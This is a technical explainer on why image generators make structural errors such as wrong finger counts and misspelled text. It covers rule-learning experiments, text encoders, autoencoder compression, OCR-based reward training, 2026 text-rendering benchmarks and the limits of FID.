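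The findings on training data and sampling steps favour the smoothing theory for simple peaks, but they may not apply to images. In Fu and colleagues' tests on hands, a more accurate sampler with more steps did not reduce finger-count errors among the countable hands. This fits the local theory better, but the result is hard to interpret because the sampler and the number of steps changed together.

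Both explanations have difficulty accounting for when errors occur. Aithal and colleagues found that their shape images settled between steps 850 and 700 of a process that counts down from 1,000, when the picture is still mostly noise. In the local theory, the window is wide at that stage, which should help prevent duplicates. In the tests with peaks, harmful smoothing appeared only near the end of the process.

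Kamb and Ganguli's black and white images could provide a clearer test. A trained network that works locally should produce black and white patches, while one that interpolates between the two images should produce a uniform grey. Interpolation in an internal representation could look different, so this would test only the pixel version of the theory.

Another test could use the locality gap from *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026). This is the extra error that the best possible denoiser makes in one region when it cannot use distant pixels. The gap is zero only if the exact score is local. Researchers could build a dataset with zero gap but sharp jumps between modes, for example by keeping every rule within a small window. Errors on this dataset could not come from missing distant information, so they would support the smoothing theory.

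Both causes may operate in the same generator. Bhosale and colleagues mention related work that attributes garbled text to a local generation bias, but they reduced several other kinds of error by making the score steeper. Researchers could test the two causes on hands by training four versions of one network, with a narrow or wide window and with or without VSM. If widening the window corrected the finger count without making the score steeper, locality would be the main cause. If VSM corrected it with the window unchanged, the main cause would be smoothing.

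## Experiments that train generators on images obeying a known rule

Researchers test whether a generator can learn a rule by building a training set of images that all obey it, training the generator on them, and counting how often its output breaks the rule. Because no training image breaks the rule, any clear generated image that does is a structural hallucination in the strict sense.

Each generated image falls into one of four categories: it is too unclear to judge, it breaks the rule, it copies a training image, or it obeys the rule in a combination that the training set did not contain. Only images in the last category suggest that the generator has learned the rule, because a generator that only copied training images would also obey it perfectly. Even these images suggest learning only if they appear more often than they would by chance.

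### Brackets and sums

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two such rules in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*. In the first task, each image showed a row of round brackets, with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right ones. The researchers trained one U-Net with attention on 64 rows of 8 brackets, half of the valid rows of that length, and another on about 1,640 rows of 16 brackets, 5 per cent of the valid rows.

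The networks soon drew clear brackets, but about half of their rows broke the rule, the same share as among random rows. The networks had therefore learned what a bracket looks like but not how many to draw. With 8 brackets, the network eventually copied many training rows, though 25 per cent of its output still broke the rule. With 16, its rows followed the rule no more often than random rows throughout training.

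In the second task, each image contained two rows of two handwritten digits, and both rows had to have the same sum, as in 2 + 9 and 7 + 4. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 obey this rule. Lu and colleagues withheld 200 of these and trained the models on the other 470. A diffusion transformer obeyed the rule in about 90 per cent of its images and a U-Net in 20.6 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for digits chosen at random.

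Nearly all of this success came from repeating digit combinations memorised from the training images, because the networks had not learned to add. Combinations withheld from training made up less than 0.5 per cent of either network's output, compared with about 2 per cent expected from random choice.

### Why pairs can hide a rule

The bracket task is an example of a parity rule. Its simplest version has three entries, each 1 or −1, whose product must be 1. The four valid combinations are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

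All four possible pairs of values appear equally often in any two of the three entries, so one entry gives no information about another, although any two together determine the third. A generator that chooses each entry separately reproduces the correct frequencies for every entry and every pair, but it produces all eight combinations, and half of them break the rule.

The same example explains why training does little to correct this. Let t₁ be the best estimate of the first entry from its own noisy value, on a scale from −1 to 1, and define t₂ and t₃ in the same way. The best estimate of the first entry from all three noisy values is

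(t₁ + t₂ · t₃) / (1 + t₁ · t₂ · t₃)

A network that uses only the first entry outputs t₁. If the noise is strong and all three estimates are 0.1, the full formula gives about 0.11, so the rule barely changes the answer. With 16 entries, the product t₂ · t₃ becomes a product of 15 estimates, which is only about 0.00003 even if each estimate is 0.5. The other entries help only when the noise is so weak that the first entry is nearly readable by itself, so learning the rule improves a network's output very little.

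Any two symbols are exactly independent only in the bracket task, though Lu and colleagues state that this holds for both of their tasks. Among the valid sums, each digit has a correlation of 1/3 with the digits in the other row and −1/3 with the digit beside it. The networks still did not learn to add, so a network can fail to learn a rule even when the rule creates correlations between pairs of symbols.

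### The Local Dependency Ratio

Lu and colleagues call the tendency to generate each symbol mainly from its own part of the image "local generation bias". To measure it, they choose a region R, such as the top left digit, and calculate how strongly the network's output there responds to small changes in each input pixel. The Local Dependency Ratio (LDR) is the share of this response that comes from the region itself:

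LDR = average of [ Σ (∂sᵢ/∂xⱼ)² over i and j in R ] / [ Σ (∂sᵢ/∂xⱼ)² over i in R and all j ]

Here sᵢ is the network's output at pixel i and xⱼ is the noisy input at pixel j. The average is over many noisy images. An LDR of 1 means the output in a region depends only on the input in that region. If all four digits influenced the top left one equally, the LDR would be 0.25.

In the digit task, the U-Net's LDR stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's LDR started high and fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, just as its share of valid sums rose. Since those sums were copies, a falling LDR can indicate memorisation. Even a perfect network would remove the noise from a pen stroke mainly by using the pixels around it, so a high LDR doesn't prove that a network is faulty.

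Both networks include attention, so these results agree with Lukoianov and colleagues' view that locality does not come only from the network's design.

Lu and colleagues also estimated the LDR of two large released models, using the prompt "A blackboard with formulas". For FLUX.1-dev, it was 0.93 at the start of sampling and about 0.8 afterwards. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fell from 0.97 to 0.45, and the researchers do not know why. Calculating the LDR exactly would have needed too much memory, so they approximated it by adding small random changes to the input.

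They proved two theorems about two-layer networks. Both assume that each entry is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and that every pair of entries is independent, as in the parity example. The first theorem says that if each output initially depends only on its own entry, training never changes this, and the LDR remains 1. This is because the training signal for using a second entry is an average of products, each containing that entry's noisy value. That value has a mean of zero and is independent of the rest of the product, so the signal is zero.

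The second theorem shows that a wide enough network starting with small random weights very probably enters this state early in training, with its LDR as close to 1 as one likes. The proof uses an approximation that holds only while the network's outputs are small, so it does not establish that the network stays there. In a test with 8 and 16 entries, the training error fell in three stages. The network generated locally, using only one entry, through the first two stages, which together lasted a long time, but came close to the correct function in the third.

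### Learning the rule before memorising the images

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) measured how long the delay lasts. They trained diffusion transformers on images of 36 black or white pixels, with each image divided into groups and a parity rule applied to every group. Larger groups made the rule harder. With 4,096 training images, the results were as follows.

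| Pixels in each group | Training steps until over 90% of images obeyed the rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 |
| 3 | About 10,000 |
| 4 | About 100,000 |
| 6 | Not reliably learned |
| 9 or more | Not learned in 1,000,000 steps |

The network began to copy training images after roughly 35 · N^1.14 steps, where N is the number of training images, almost regardless of the rule. This gives about 95,000 steps for 1,024 images and 460,000 for 4,096. A generator can produce new, correct images only between learning the rule and starting to copy, a period that Wang and colleagues call the innovation window. With groups of six, networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images began copying before they learned the rule, while those trained on larger sets learned the rule first.

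These results qualify Lu and colleagues' conclusion. Diffusion models can learn parity, but only for small groups and with enough data. Lu and colleagues' U-Net had only 64 different rows of 8 brackets to learn from, so it may have started copying them too soon. Their rows of 16 were longer than any group that Wang and colleagues' networks mastered.

Even the successes were modest, because a group of three pixels has just four correct patterns, and the training images contain all of them many times. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the correct groups in the output had appeared in training, and that the novelty came from how the generators combined them. This resembles the patch mosaics in Kamb and Ganguli's theory.

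A rule that involves the whole image can still be easy to learn. When every image had to contain the same number of white pixels, the network learned the rule about as quickly as it learned parity in pairs. A network can estimate this number by adding up the pixels, and changing one pixel changes the total by only one. Computing parity requires multiplying the pixels instead, and changing any one of them reverses the answer.

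Several easy rules can be hard to learn together. In a Latin square, each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. The network learned the row rule alone within 1,000 training steps. When it had to follow both rules, it produced many new, valid squares, but its accuracy stayed well below 100%. The same happened with small Sudoku grids.

The order of generation may matter for such puzzles. *Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models* (2025) tested image generators on Sudoku grids made of handwritten digits. A standard diffusion model, which removes noise from all cells together, failed. Generating the cells in sequence greatly reduced errors, and the network itself could predict a good order.

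Wang and colleagues also trained autoregressive models on the parity images. These models learned the rule sooner than diffusion models of the same size but began copying much sooner, so their innovation window was shorter. Generating an image piece by piece therefore does not remove the problem.

### Rules about lengths and sizes

In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) studied rules that an image can break slightly, such as how long a shadow should be, unlike parity and sums, which are either right or wrong. They trained small diffusion models on four sets of simple drawings, each with a coarse rule and an exact one, and measured 2,000 generated images per set.

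| Drawing | Coarse rule | Exact rule | R² | R² with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides of the pole | Sun, top of the pole and end of the shadow on one line | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Two rectangles | Left one is taller | Heights fit their distances from the viewpoint | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Two touching circles | Different sizes | One is √2 times as wide as the other | 0.57 | 0.67 |
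| Two squares | Upper one is smaller | Lower one is 1.5 times as wide | 0.79 | 0.84 |

R² measures how well the generated shapes follow the exact rule, and is close to 1 for the training images. The networks learned the coarse rules almost perfectly. Only one usable image broke a coarse rule, by putting the sun and the shadow on the same side of the pole. This count excludes the 25 to 42 per cent of generated images that lacked a required shape or were otherwise unusable.

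The exact rules were much harder. In the sun drawings, only 10 generated images came within 1 per cent of the correct ratio. That is a strict standard for images of 32 by 32 pixels, because the pole is only 6 to 13 pixels tall and an error of one pixel changes its height by 8 to 16 per cent. But doubling the resolution hardly helped, so pixel size cannot be the whole explanation. Ten times as many training images, longer training and larger transformers hardly helped either.

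Han and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate drawings that obeyed the exact rule from those that obeyed only the coarse one, and used it to guide sampling. The gains were small (last column of the table). The classifier was right only 60 to 80 per cent of the time, so its guidance was unreliable.

They also proved that a simple two-layer network has a constant error on a rule that links two parts of an image. But their proof gives each part its own neurons, which receive no input from the other part, so it is weak evidence about the networks in their experiments, which included attention. Lu and colleagues' theorems are more informative, because their network could use every entry and training still led it to use only one.

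Han and colleagues chose their rules after seeing similar errors in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and other released models. They generated five images for each prompt and picked out unreasonable ones, so the examples do not give an error rate. One example is a toy lion whose reflection faced the wrong way. One of their error categories, sunflowers that do not face the sun, is doubtful because mature sunflowers generally face east all day.

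### Requested numbers and a large model

The experiments so far mostly used generators that receive no instructions. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained generators to follow requests for colours, positions or numbers of objects in computer-rendered scenes. In the counting task, the generator received a number from one to ten and had to draw that many spheres. Drawing the wrong number is a failure to follow the request rather than a structural error, but drawing exactly eight spheres requires a similar ability to drawing exactly five fingers.

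Counting accuracy was almost perfect with 2,000 training images, because the generators had memorised them. It dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 images, which the generators could not memorise and which were still too few to learn from. It recovered with 100,000. Accuracy for the colours and positions of two objects was above 90 per cent at every size. The size of the training set mattered more than whether some numbers were much rarer in it than others.

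With 10,000 training images, counting accuracy peaked early and then fell, even as the training error kept improving. Accuracy dropped first for the largest counts. Counting accuracy was much higher when each sphere in the training images had to stay within one cell of a fixed layout, so much of the difficulty comes from letting objects appear anywhere.

Jeong and colleagues found a similar decline in a large model when they further trained Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 images with text prompts, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The model got better at placing objects relative to one another but worse at counting them, while the training error fell in both cases. The training was brief and used few images, so the result does not show what large-scale training on well-labelled counts would do.

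They also withheld some combinations, so that a generator might see red spheres and groups of four spheres but never four red spheres. The more combinations they withheld, the worse the generators did on them. When half were missing, the generators typically drew one sphere too many or too few. With pairs of everyday objects, such as two laptops, the generators often drew only one.

### Whether these rules are harsher than hands or words

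Parity rules are an extreme case because knowing one bracket or pixel doesn't help predict any other single one. By contrast, the position and width of one finger help predict those of the next, and in English the letter q is nearly always followed by u. A generator that fails at parity might therefore still learn anatomy or spelling.

Lu and colleagues' own results support this objection. They trained a U-Net on rows of brackets in which every opening bracket had a matching closing bracket. After a period of errors, the network learned to produce valid rows, including new ones. This rule looks more complicated than parity, but it leaves obvious clues, such as the first bracket always opening and the last always closing.

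Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, studied rules with several levels, like a grammar in which letters form words and words form phrases. If each symbol can be written in m ways, learning the rules at level ℓ requires a number of examples proportional to m^(ℓ+1). With m = 10, each further level needs ten times as much data. That is a lot of data, but the rules are still learnable because a network can discover each level from correlations between neighbouring parts.

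Generators trained on a moderate amount of data learned the lower levels but not the higher ones, so their output was correct in small stretches but inconsistent as a whole. Favero and colleagues found a similar pattern with real photographs. The generated images became coherent over larger distances as training continued or the training set grew. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a related test in which a generator received 1,024 examples of a five-level grammar that takes about 10,000 to learn. It never learned the top two levels, and its output became consistent as a whole only when it started memorising its training examples.

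Generators can therefore learn rules that leave clues in neighbouring parts, but they learn short-range rules first and need more data for long-range ones. With too little data, they produce images that have convincing details but are faulty as a whole.

Lu and colleagues also trained a U-Net on pictures of 1,000 common English words. Although letters in real words are correlated, the network first produced misspelled words and later copied the training words. This experiment does not show whether the network could learn spelling, because 1,000 words do not determine which other strings of letters are words. Even a generator that had learned everything it could from them would produce some non-words.

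Correlations between neighbours may even lead a network to add extra fingers, since most fingers have another beside them. To stop at five, the network has to recognise the thumb and the little finger as the ends of the row, or keep track of the total.

Finger counting is probably closer to the rule about the total number of white pixels than to parity. That rule was easy, but the pixels were always in the same places. Fingers move and bend, so their positions vary, as do those of Jeong and colleagues' freely placed spheres. The 5,050 hand photographs used to train Fu and colleagues' generator, part of a collection called CountHalluSet, may also have been too few. Researchers could retrain the generator on much larger sets, one showing hands in a single pose and another showing them in many. If the errors disappeared for the single pose but persisted for the varied ones, the main obstacle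 would be the variety of positions rather than the count itself.

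## Why generated text is misspelled, and what improved it

The prompt usually contains the correct spelling, unlike the correct number of fingers. A request for a bakery with a sign that reads "FRESH BREAD DAILY" includes every letter the generator needs, but a generator from 2022 might still have produced "FRESH BRAED DALY" in attractive gold lettering.

Spelling can be lost at several points between the prompt and the picture. The text encoder may receive word pieces instead of individual letters, and the autoencoder may blur strokes only a few pixels wide. If the captions in the training data left out the words shown in the pictures, the generator had little chance to learn how written words should look in an image. The generator may also draw letters that are each plausible but don't spell the intended word.

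### Scoring a misspelled sign

Researchers usually check spelling by running optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in an image, and comparing its output with the requested words. Word accuracy is the share of words that match exactly. On the bakery sign only "FRESH" is right, so word accuracy is 1/3, or 33 per cent.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "BRAED" into "BREAD" takes two substitutions, and changing "DALY" into "DAILY" takes one insertion, so the edit distance is 3. The requested text has 17 characters including spaces, which gives a score of

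1 − 3/17 = 0.82

Some tests score each word separately and average the results, which for this sign gives (1 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.80. Papers use "accuracy" for both exact-match scores and scores based on edit distance, although this sign gets 33 per cent by exact match and about 80 per cent by edit distance.

### Text encoders that receive word pieces

Most text encoders divide a prompt into tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rarer ones, and look up each token in a table of numbers. The entry for "bread" does not list its letters, so an encoder can learn about spelling only indirectly, from how people use words in its training text.

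In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) measured how much encoders learn about spelling in this way. Their WikiSpell test requires a model to spell a given word letter by letter. They compared T5, a token-based model whose encoder Google used in its Imagen generator, with ByT5, which reads text byte by byte and so receives every letter. They also tested PaLM, a far larger token-based language model.

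| Model | Input | Parameters | Most common 1% of words | Rarest half of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | Tokens | 11 billion | 66% | 65% |
| ByT5-Base | Bytes | 0.3 billion | 97% | 97% |
| PaLM | Tokens | 540 billion | 100% | 99% |

The researchers kept the T5 and ByT5 encoders fixed, as developers often do in an image generator. When they trained all of T5-XXL on spelling, its score rose to 90 per cent on rare words but reached only 68 per cent on common ones. Rare words break into pieces that recur in other words, so the model can learn to spell those pieces. A common word is often a single token, so the model can't learn its spelling from other words.

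Liu and colleagues then trained image generators that differed only in their text encoder. They asked for signs showing one of 500 words, made four images per word and checked the spelling with OCR. The ByT5 generators were more accurate than the T5 generators by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. The paper's main figures are a rise in accuracy from 75 to 94 per cent on common words and from 47 to 83 per cent on rare ones. The 75 and 47 per cent figures apparently come from a version of Imagen that also used T5 but had trained 6.6 times as long.

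The two encoders also led to different errors. The T5 generators added a false "-ed" to irregular verbs in 11 per cent of images, writing "fighted" for "fought", for example. This suggests that they partly derived the spelling from the meaning. They also misspelled at least a tenth of the common words in all four images. The ByT5 generators did neither. But both types sometimes dropped, repeated or merged letters, so these errors must have another cause.

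On general prompts, raters found that images made with T5 matched the request better than those made with a byte-only encoder 60 per cent of the time. Combining T5 with a small ByT5 encoder closed this gap while keeping the better spelling, and made the encoder only 4.8 per cent larger.

Many newer generators spell well without a letter-aware encoder. *i1* (Zeng, Luo et al., 2026) compared five families of token-based encoders and chose one for a generator that competes with leading models on tests of text rendering and other abilities. PaLM shows that a token-based model can learn spelling, though it was much larger than these encoders. The generators may also learn spelling from the text in their training images.

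### Strokes lost in compression

Even if the generator gets the spelling right, the autoencoder may be unable to represent it. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TokBench* by compressing and restoring 6,000 real images containing about 76,000 pieces of text, then checking whether OCR could still read each piece. They included only text that OCR had read correctly in the original images, so most failures come from the compression.

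| Method | Small text, 512-pixel image | Small text, 1024-pixel image | Large text, 1024-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 92.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev autoencoder | 70.3% | 83.7% | 98.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder | 56.6% | 74.9% | 98.5% |
| SDXL autoencoder | 16.5% | 31.4% | 96.3% |
| LlamaGen autoencoder, factor 16 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 67.6% |

At 1024 pixels, SDXL's autoencoder would probably preserve a large "FRESH BREAD DAILY" over a shop but garble the opening hours on its door. Compression therefore explains much of the unreadable small print in older images, but few of the misspelled shop names.

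The autoencoders of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 all reduce each side of the image by a factor of 8. They differ in how many numbers they store at each position of the code: SDXL stores 4 and the other two store 16. The total is

N = C · H · W / f²

where C is the count per position, H and W are the image's height and width in pixels, and f is the compression factor. For a 1024 by 1024 image, SDXL's code has 65,536 numbers and FLUX.1's has 262,144.

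The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same formula to justify stronger compression. One of its autoencoders has a factor of 16 but stores 64 numbers per position, so its code is as large as FLUX.1's. The developers also trained it on artificial text with characters 5 to 20 pixels in size. They placed the text over photographs because text on plain white backgrounds did not prepare the autoencoder well for real pictures.

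In Wu and colleagues' tests, the design of an autoencoder mattered more than extra text in its training data. With the original data, changing the factor from 16 to 8 raised the share of correctly restored words from 3.0 to 26.0 per cent. Adding 230,000 text-rich images at a factor of 8 raised it to 27.5 per cent. Qwen's developers trained on billions of images, so their text data may have had a larger effect.

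Some generators avoid this loss by working directly on pixels. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports that its model, one of these generators, reached a word accuracy of 91 per cent on CVTG-2K, a test with several pieces of English text per image, compared with 90 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 83 for Qwen-Image. But it scores far below GPT Image 2 when each image contains much more text, so removing the autoencoder does not solve the whole problem.

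### Captions and artificial text

If a training photograph shows a bakery sign but its caption is only "a street in Lyon", the caption leaves out the words on the sign. The generator can learn from this example that shops have lettering, but not which letters spell a given word.

The evidence that captions cause misspellings is less direct than the evidence about encoders. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 images from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. About 71 per cent contained text, and about 60 per cent had captions that corresponded to visible text. Captions therefore left out the text entirely less often than one might expect, but a caption that matched a shop's name could still omit all the other text in the image.

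Developers now often have a vision-language model write new captions. *Residual Decoder Adapter* (2026), a study of text in autoregressive generators, includes an instruction for the model to quote every visible piece of text and say roughly where it is. Zeng and colleagues found that long captions produced better generators than short ones, though these generators did worse on short prompts unless a language model expanded the prompts first. Their finding concerns overall performance, so it does not show how much quoting the text improves spelling.

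The text in an artificial training image is known exactly, because a program draws it from a font. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) began training with single words and common Latin letters, then moved on to paragraphs and other scripts. *EasyText* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first trained its generator on a million artificial images with text in many languages, then refined it on 20,000 carefully chosen images.

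### Letters that do not add up to a word

The ByT5 images have dropped and repeated letters, which shows that a generator can misspell a word even when it receives the full spelling. The local generation bias described earlier would produce such errors, since each letter can look right by itself.

How the prompt enters the network also affects the accuracy of generated text. Zeng and colleagues trained three generators with the same text encoder, autoencoder and images, and tested them on LongText-Bench, which scores the accuracy of longer text from 0 to 1. A generator that used cross-attention scored 0.211. One that processed the prompt and the image together as a single sequence scored 0.293. A third, which also had separate weights for text and image, scored 0.439.

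In the cross-attention design, the prompt's vectors stay the same while the network processes the image. In the other two designs, the network updates them along with the image, which might help it relate each letter to the letters around it. The extra weights in the third design could also explain part of its lead.

### Giving the generator the shape of the letters

Another remedy is to draw the words in an ordinary font and give the generator the drawing along with the prompt. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of images with a lot of text, describes several such systems. GlyphControl (2023) adds a network branch that receives a picture of the letters in their intended positions. TextDiffuser (2023) first predicts a mask showing where each character belongs, then generates the image to fit it. AnyText (2024) combines the drawn letters and their positions with features from an OCR model.

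The generator then has to copy shapes and match them to the scene, so it no longer has to produce the spelling itself. But a person has to provide the layout or a program has to predict it, and a bad prediction can spoil the image. Small letters also remain difficult. *UniGlyph* (2025), which introduces a rival method, found that earlier systems of this kind succeeded only partly on small areas of text.

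Copying also works poorly in scripts the generator has not learned. *GlyphAtlas* (2026) reports tests of FLUX-Text, which uses drawn letters to replace text in photographs. Without language-specific training, it got 20.8 per cent of Korean texts and 2.7 per cent of Arabic ones exactly right. Its scores based on edit distance were much higher, at 0.53 and 0.37, so many of the failed texts were partly correct.

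### Generators tied to a language model

Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, so an image generator built around one can use what the language model learned about spelling. This is a plausible reason why OpenAI's autoregressive GPT Image models handled text better than DALL-E 3. Drawing the image in a fixed order might also help with spelling, as it might with counting.

However, many autoregressive generators choose each piece of the image from a fixed list of codes, which can lose fine detail. LlamaGen's autoencoder works this way, and it was the worst at restoring small text in the table above. *InsightTok* (2026) presents an autoencoder for autoregressive generators that is designed to preserve text and faces.

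Diffusion models can also use a language model to read the prompt. Qwen-Image does, and scored 41 out of 100 on *UltraText Bench*, compared with 38 for GPT Image 1 and 99 for GPT Image 2. GPT Image 1 was already autoregressive, so the drawing order cannot explain most of the progress.

### Training with a text-reading reward

OCR can help train a generator as well as test it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used it for reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the generator's output and training makes high-scoring output more likely. They started with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training repeats four steps:

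1. The generator makes a group of images from the same prompt, such as a sign with a given text.
2. OCR reads each image, and the program calculates the reward r = max(1 − edit distance / length of the requested text, 0).
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes the sampling steps that led to images with a positive A more likely, and those that led to a negative A less likely.

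If four signs receive rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the values of A are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The generator therefore learns mainly from the best and worst signs.

This requires random variation during sampling, but flow matching normally turns the same starting noise into the same image. Adding fresh noise at each step and correcting for it introduced this variation while keeping the overall distribution of images the same. Training also used only 10 sampling steps instead of the usual 40, which made it more than four times faster.

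Training on 20,000 prompts raised the generator's score on 1,000 test prompts from 59 to 92 per cent. This score is the average reward, which is based on edit distance, not the share of signs spelled perfectly. If each character had an independent 92 per cent chance of being right, only about a quarter of 17-character signs would be perfect (0.92¹⁷ ≈ 0.24). Errors probably cluster in the worst images, so the real share is likely higher.

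Rewarding a generator only for its text can make the rest of the image worse, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Without the penalty, the text score was slightly higher, at 93 per cent, but a measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 3.66. With it, image quality was almost unchanged, at 4.06.

Later methods made modest gains on the same generator. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one that reached 95 per cent. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) applied a similar reward to a generator that needs only four steps and raised its score from 49 to 89 per cent. Training can also become unstable. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), the original method broke down after about 500 training steps when the reward combined spelling with general image quality.

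*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in OCR-based rewards. OCR software is designed to recover the intended words, so it often reads a malformed letter as the correct one or ignores a smeared area. A generator can then earn a full reward for a letter with a missing stroke. On English images, the three OCR programs tested identified no malformed characters. GPT-5 did little better, with an F1 score of 0.17 (F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

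Researchers trained a vision-language model to mark malformed characters, then used it to reward image generators for both correct spelling and well-formed characters. On the researchers' own English test, training with an ordinary OCR reward raised FLUX.1-dev's spelling score from 0.34 to 0.60, while training with the new reward raised it to 0.72. This comparison favours the new reward because the same model provided both the reward and the final score. Under CVTG-2K's original scoring, both rewards raised the score from 0.49 to 0.78.

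How much reward training helps also depends on how good the generator already is. In the same study, the OCR reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on CVTG-2K from 0.37 to 0.51 but left its score on LongText-Bench at 0.30.

### Long, small and non-Latin text in 2026

By 2026, the best generators could fill a page with mostly correct text in English or Chinese. *UltraText Bench*, published in October, tests this with 432 prompts for signs, menus, invoices and similar images. A vision-language model compares each image with the requested text and rates it from 0 to 100. Correct and complete text counts for 60 per cent of the score and legibility for 30. The table shows some of the results and the average number of characters per prompt.

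| Generator | English, 490 characters | English, 2,387 characters | Chinese, 744 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 97.7 | 75.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 97.3 | 77.2 | 18.2 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base | 84.2 | 57.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 86.5 | 42.9 | 49.9 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 81.0 | 29.5 | 28.2 |
| FLUX.2 [Dev] | 86.8 | 35.7 | 11.8 |
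| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 18.5 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

The longer prompts also spread the text over more areas of the image, so length alone may not explain the decline. The scores are ratings, not percentages of correct characters, and the paper gives no figures for how closely they match human judgements. One image of computer code generated by GPT Image 2 got full marks even though some of its small characters were degraded.

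Legible text is not always correct. Z-Image-Turbo, a fast open model, got 74 for legibility but only 41 for having the right text.

Older tests no longer separate the best generators. *HiDream-O1-Image* reports that its generator scores 0.98 on LongText-Bench in both English and Chinese, slightly above GPT Image 2 at 0.96. The same generator scores much lower on the denser pages, so a high LongText-Bench score is now weak evidence that a generator renders text well. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) notes that LongText-Bench mostly uses texts of under 100 characters and can give high scores to images with visible flaws.

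The rendering of Chinese text improved especially fast between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2. OpenAI also presented its April 2026 release, ChatGPT Images 2.0, as better at non-Latin text, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. FLUX-Text's failures in Arabic suggest that results for Chinese may not carry over to scripts with less training data.

The errors also differ by script. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026), which tests the editing of text in images, found that generators sometimes put Hebrew and Arabic characters in the wrong order while keeping the layout intact. In Vietnamese, Bengali and Yoruba, they lost or damaged the small marks that distinguish one word from another. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, they could produce convincing characters that formed the wrong word.

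Artificial images of text and rewards for correct spelling are harder to use for rare scripts. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) found that OCR models still perform poorly on all but a handful of scripts, so they cannot reliably check a generator's spelling in the others. The 148 least-supported scripts in that study had a median of one usable font, which limits how varied the artificial images can be.

### Why spelling was easier to improve

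Spelling is unusually easy to check. The prompt contains the correct text, OCR can quickly read the text in the image, and the two strings can be compared exactly. Developers can also make as many correct training examples as they like in any script with enough fonts. Most other structural rules lack these advantages. A prompt for a woman waving does not specify how many fingers should be visible, and checking a shadow requires knowing where the light is.

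Automatic checking was one of several causes of progress. Better autoencoders made it possible to draw small letters, and changes in network design improved long text before any reward training. These improvements may help with other fine details, while a language model's knowledge of spelling helps only with text.

The *Flow-GRPO* experiments suggest that automatic checks can help with other rules too. The researchers used an object detector to reward images that matched the prompt in number of objects and in other features, such as colour and position. Counting accuracy rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Training a generator on prompts for two to four objects also raised its accuracy on prompts for five or six, from 13 to 48 per cent, so it had learned something about counting that applied beyond the numbers in its training prompts.

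Fingers are harder to check than separate objects because a program would have to distinguish a hidden finger from a missing one. Otherwise, it would penalise a correct picture of someone holding a cup.

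## Why quality scores miss structural errors, and how the errors are counted

Fingers are hard to check automatically, so researchers usually compare image generators with general quality scores, most often the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A generator can improve its FID while drawing more hands with the wrong number of fingers. Researchers have to count such errors separately, and the programs that do the counting also make mistakes.

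### How FID works

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A program passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 object classes of a collection called ImageNet. Just before the final classification, it records 2,048 numbers, known as features. For each set of images, it then calculates the mean of every feature and the covariances between features. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) gives the formula as

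FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here μᵣ and Σᵣ are the means and covariances for the real images, and μ₉ and Σ₉ are those for the generated ones. Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If there were only one feature, with standard deviations σᵣ and σ₉, the formula would shrink to

FID = (μᵣ − μ₉)² + (σᵣ − σ₉)²

Suppose this feature responds to long, skin-coloured edges. Its values for real photographs of hands have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. In the generated set, one hand in ten has a sixth finger, which raises the feature's value for that hand by 1. The mean becomes 10.1 and the standard deviation about 2.02, so FID is about 0.0105. If the generator instead drew every hand with five fingers but slightly blurred, so that each value fell by 0.5, FID would be 0.25, about 24 times as high.

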